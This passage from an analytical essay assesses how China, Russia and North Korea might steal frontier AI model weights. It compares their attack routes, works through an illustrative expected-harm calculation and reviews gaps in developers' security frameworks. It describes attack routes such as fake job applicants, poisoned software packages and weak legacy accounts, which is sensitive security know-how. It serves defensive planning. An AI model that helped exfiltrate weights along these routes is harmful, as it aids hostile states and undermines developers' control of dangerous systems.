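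None of this involved copying weights. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) describes foreign entities "cracking into" American networks, but the memo itself describes accounts querying a model. The Examiner also reports Kratsios's point that the distilled copies lack the full abilities of the originals. Distillation therefore meets only part of a Chinese developer's demand for American models, and the developer still has a reason to want the weights.

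The accusers compete with the companies they accuse. Academics at Fudan University in Shanghai read the memo as a new round of technology controls, driven by American unease about China's open-source models. Even if Anthropic's count is right, it is evidence of what Chinese companies want, and China's spies may want something else.

The best-documented Chinese case is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he was founding an AI company in China, and he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer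 by copying Google's. He also applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai.

The documents covered Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them together to train and run large models. The department does not mention weights, and it does not say that a Chinese intelligence service directed him. What he took would be useful to a country that has engineers and factories and wants to build its own systems. His method would not have worked for weights, because two thousand pages might fill 20 megabytes, about a hundred-thousandth of a two-terabyte model. Still, the uploads went on for nearly a year, which suggests that Google monitored its staff poorly at the time.

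The closest Russian hackers are known to have come to a frontier model was in a breach of Microsoft. In January 2024 the company disclosed that the group behind the SolarWinds attack had been reading some of its employees' email since November 2023. The hackers guessed the password of an old test account that lacked multifactor authentication. They used its permissions to reach the mailboxes of senior managers and of security and legal staff, and looked first for what Microsoft knew about them. Microsoft said it had no evidence that they had reached its AI systems. In March it said they had since used information from the emails to access some of its source code.

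Microsoft was then OpenAI's main cloud provider, so a group that could move around inside Microsoft was closer to OpenAI's weights than an ordinary hacker would be. But the hackers appear to have been looking for information about themselves and Microsoft's customers. Nobody has publicly shown that a Russian service has tried to steal model weights.

### The three states side by side

The table gives a judgement for each state and the evidence or inference behind it.

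| Measure | China | Russia | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in weights | High. Inferred from distillation and from Ding's thefts, though neither took weights | Uncertain, perhaps moderate. Inferred from its lack of a frontier developer | Low to moderate. Inferred from thefts aimed at money and weapons designs |
| Hacking ability | Highest, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community | Very high, according to the same agencies and the Microsoft and SolarWinds cases | High, especially at deceiving employees. Inferred from the Bybit theft |
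| Ability to use a stolen model | Highest. Trend Micro reports that it has its own AI hardware | Enough for its spies. Inferred from the price of about 20 servers | Enough for a small group of hackers. Inferred from the cost of renting a server |
| Harm if they succeed | Greatest for a model that speeds up AI research. Inferred from the size of its AI industry | Greatest for a model that finds software flaws. Inferred from its war and its record of hacking | Larger thefts and some risk of help with weapons. Inferred from its past thefts and weapons programmes |
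| How often they reach AI companies | Often, mostly as customers, by Anthropic's count of accounts | Rarely in public. Microsoft is the nearest case | Often, mostly by chance. Okta's interview data and the infected software that OpenAI ran |

The first row is the weakest because it rests on what each state has done in other fields. The last row is biased towards attackers who get caught. North Korea's fake workers apply for thousands of jobs and leave a long trail, while a Chinese or Russian team might spend a year inside a developer without anyone finding a trace.

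On harm, the threat assessment adds evidence about biological weapons that the record of North Korean spying did not contain. The agencies judge that China, Russia and North Korea probably all know how to produce and use traditional biological weapons. All three have sought highly infectious pathogens in the past, and North Korea "continues to pursue" them. This makes Nevo's fear about rogue states more relevant to North Korea than the information Andariel sought had suggested. It doesn't show that a model would help, since scientists in a state programme may already know what a model could tell them. Russia's intelligence services have used the Novichok nerve agent in two assassination attempts since 2018, and its army has used chemical weapons in thousands of attacks in Ukraine since 2022.

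### A worked example

Suppose a developer between SL2 and SL3 has just trained a model with hacking abilities it does not intend to release. A foothold is a computer or login at the company that foreign hackers control, though they were not after its weights when they got in.

Expected thefts per year = (chance of a deliberate campaign × chance it succeeds) + (footholds per year × chance that one exposes the weights)

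All the numbers below are illustrative. North Korea's 20 percent chance of success is the middle of the range estimated earlier for a serious campaign, and the 0.5 percent chance that a foothold exposes the weights comes from an earlier guess. The harm score runs from 0 to 10. Russia gets 10 because it is at war and could give the stolen model to hundreds of spies. North Korea gets 8 because it has little fear of retaliation but few chips. China gets 4 because its own models are nearly as good and it has the most to lose from a traceable attack.

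| | China | Russia | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footholds per year | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Chance of a deliberate campaign in a year | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Chance that a campaign succeeds | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Expected thefts per year | 0.16 | 0.035 | 0.03 |
| Harm per theft | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Expected harm per year | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

North Korea ranks first for break-ins, Russia for harm per theft, and China for expected thefts and expected harm. North Korea is narrowly last on expected thefts and expected harm, the two measures a chief executive would probably care about most. Its expected thefts almost equal Russia's, and two thirds of them come from footholds that nobody in Pyongyang planned, compared with about 6 percent of China's.

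China's lead depends on the 50 percent chance assigned to a deliberate campaign, which is the estimate with the least evidence behind it. At 25 percent, China's expected harm would be 0.34, just below Russia's. The 50 percent estimate may be too high, because the table implies a theft from this developer every four or five years across all three states, and several companies are in a similar position, yet nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of weights. However, thefts may have happened and remained secret.

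North Korea would rank higher if it began to want model weights. It would pass Russia on expected harm if the chance of a campaign in a given year were 12 percent, and match China if the chance were 30 percent. After one confirmed North Korean attempt anywhere in the industry, a developer could reasonably put the chance at 12 percent.

The ranking also depends on the developer's defences. Suppose a company stops all but 5 percent of deliberate campaigns but does nothing about fake applicants and infected laptops. Expected harm falls to 0.14 for China and 0.10 for Russia, but only to 0.18 for North Korea, which now ranks first. The effect would be smaller in practice, because better protection of the weights would also make footholds less dangerous. But a company that prepares only for China's best hackers could end up with North Korea as its largest remaining threat.

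For a model used mainly to speed up AI research, the scores might instead be 10 for China, 3 for Russia and 2 for North Korea. The expected harm from theft by China would then be about 27 times that from theft by North Korea, and no plausible change to the other numbers would close that gap.

### Which attackers the developers promise to withstand

Developers publish safety frameworks that require stronger security for more dangerous models. Anthropic has gone furthest in naming the attackers it means to stop. Under its 2025 policy, a model that crossed certain thresholds had to meet a standard called ASL-3, and Anthropic would check that it was "highly protected against non-state attackers" trying to steal the weights. The policy also covered state hackers who attacked widely, but not those who targeted Anthropic specifically.

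In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed this promise. It had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but the new version excluded all insiders working for a state and sophisticated insiders of any kind.

North Korea's operations fall on both sides of that line. The promise covered the fake job tests and poisoned packages that its hackers send to thousands of programmers, but would not have covered a TraderTraitor campaign against Anthropic's engineers. On a plain reading, it would not have covered a fake remote worker either, however clumsy, because he is an insider working for a state.

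That text is no longer in force. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around published roadmaps of safety goals and regular reports on risk, and the current version, 3.4, dates from 8 July. None of the changes it lists since the rewrite widens the range of attackers that Anthropic aims to withstand. In March 2025, Anthropic had also added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. North Korea is an obvious example of such a state, so Anthropic was planning for models that would be dangerous in its hands.

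OpenAI is less specific about which attackers it plans to keep out. Its 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for a model rated High, and during development for one rated Critical. The second rule matters more for theft, because a thief can copy weights as soon as they exist. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique, noted that OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do at the Critical level, and asked it to name those attackers, as Anthropic does. Without that, it is unclear whether OpenAI's safeguards are meant to stop a North Korean campaign.

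The answer may change soon. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework after concluding that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also promised to recommend security controls to the outside companies that test Astra. A hacker who cannot get into OpenAI may try one of these companies instead, since they have access to the same model.

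Google's framework uses RAND's levels, which makes it the easiest to compare with North Korea's abilities. The September 2025 version recommends roughly SL2 for models that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate that research. A serious North Korean operation is closest to OC4, so only the SL4 recommendation is meant to stop an attacker that strong. The framework recommends its lowest level for models that are good at hacking, the kind North Korea would have most reason to steal.

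All of these are voluntary. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compared four ways to make developers more secure, drawing on interviews and on seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power and health care. They rated self-regulation low for security and judged that only standards the government enforces by law could defend against states. Enforcement would include inspections, penetration tests by the government and the power to suspend a company's operations. No AI company has worked under such a regime, so these ratings are the researchers' judgements, but the developers' own exclusions are consistent with them.

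Washington's help to AI developers has so far focused mainly on China. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes the April memo's commitments to share information and coordinate defences against distillation. A later presidential order told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to protect frontier models from theft by foreign adversaries, and The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* also presents this as a response to Chinese distillation. Warnings about the fraudulent accounts used for distillation would do little to help a developer notice a North Korean recruiter.

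### Ranking by state or by route

Some security planners would build defenses against the strongest opponent. They would argue that a developer able to withstand a top-priority Chinese operation can withstand everyone else, and doesn't need to guess what Kim Jong Un wants. RAND's security levels support this argument, since each includes everything in the levels below it.

SL5 takes a long time to reach, and nobody could reach it in 2024. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that developers might need help from national security agencies to reach the top two levels of protection for training methods, and that they should start planning now for buildings and staff vetting that could take years. In the meantime, North Korean hackers will keep sending job offers, and a team busy designing an isolated network may put off routine work such as verifying its contractors' identities.

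The alternative is to rank routes of attack, by how often anyone uses them and how close they lead to the weights. On this view the security team doesn't need to know who is behind an infected laptop, which it usually can't tell on the first day anyway. A rough list would look like this:

- Fake applicants and contractors, where North Korea comes first by a wide margin.
- Programmers' computers, infected through job tests or poisoned packages, where North Korea also comes first.
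- Existing employees who take documents abroad, where China has the only conviction.
- Fraudulent customer accounts, where Chinese companies come first, by the American companies' account.
- Forgotten accounts and suppliers' networks, where Russia has the best-known successes.
- Previously unknown software flaws, which all three have used, but China and Russia probably have more of them to spare.

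Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give this approach some support. The experts they consulted rated human routes, such as recruiting staff or exploiting careless ones, as highly feasible for attackers in all five RAND categories. Their study was about stealing training methods, which, unlike weights, can leak in a conversation. But the first step is often the same, since a hacker who wants the weights also needs someone's login.

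Ranking by route overrates the threats a company can count. A security team that logs 50 North Korean job applications and no Chinese intrusions may conclude that China is not trying. In the worked example, ranking by break-ins alone would put more than half the effort into the state with the lowest expected harm. Routes that lead closer to the weights therefore have to count for more, so that one engineer with an infected computer and access to the weights matters more than a hundred fake applicants for marketing jobs.

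With that correction, ranking threats by attack route is more useful for deciding what to do this year, because most of the fixes are cheap and work against any attacker. Ranking by state matters more for expensive projects such as an isolated network, which only the prospect of a Chinese or Russian operation involving hundreds of people justifies. A company that planned only for North Korea would probably stop at SL4.

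### Measures that work against all three, and against one

The measures that protect the weights themselves work against every state. In October 2024 Anthropic published a list of those it planned for ASL-3. Nobody would have standing access to the weights. To get temporary access, an employee would have to give a reason, use a hardware security device and get a colleague's approval. Researchers would work through tools that never gave them the file. These measures would obstruct a Chinese spy, a Russian hacker with a stolen password and a North Korean with an engineer's laptop alike. SL4's limits on outgoing data also work against all three, though they would not have stopped Ding, whose files were small.

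Two other measures on Anthropic's list would work against any attacker but would be especially effective against North Koreans because of how they get in. The company planned to scan software packages before staff could download them and to let only approved programs run on its computers. The second measure would make it harder for a fake job test to infect an engineer's work computer, because the malware hidden in the test would not be on the approved list.

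Checking that a new employee is who he claims to be is useful almost only against North Korea, because neither China nor Russia has needed to send thousands of impostors to job interviews. A developer can interview finalists in person, hand over the laptop face to face and check whether it stays at a stranger's house. Ding would have passed these checks because he was a real engineer using his own name. To catch someone like him, a company has to look for undisclosed jobs and foreign businesses among people it already trusts, a check aimed mostly at China. Looking for groups of customer accounts that work together to distil a model is also mainly a defence against Chinese companies, since North Korea has few chips to train a copy on.

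It is hard to name a measure that would work only against Russia. The Microsoft break-in began with a weak password on an old account, and any attacker could have guessed it.

Anthropic also planned to place fake model weights on its systems as a trap. Anyone who touched them would set off an alarm, but they would be most informative about North Korea, because they would show whether an intruder who came for cryptocurrency also copied the model.
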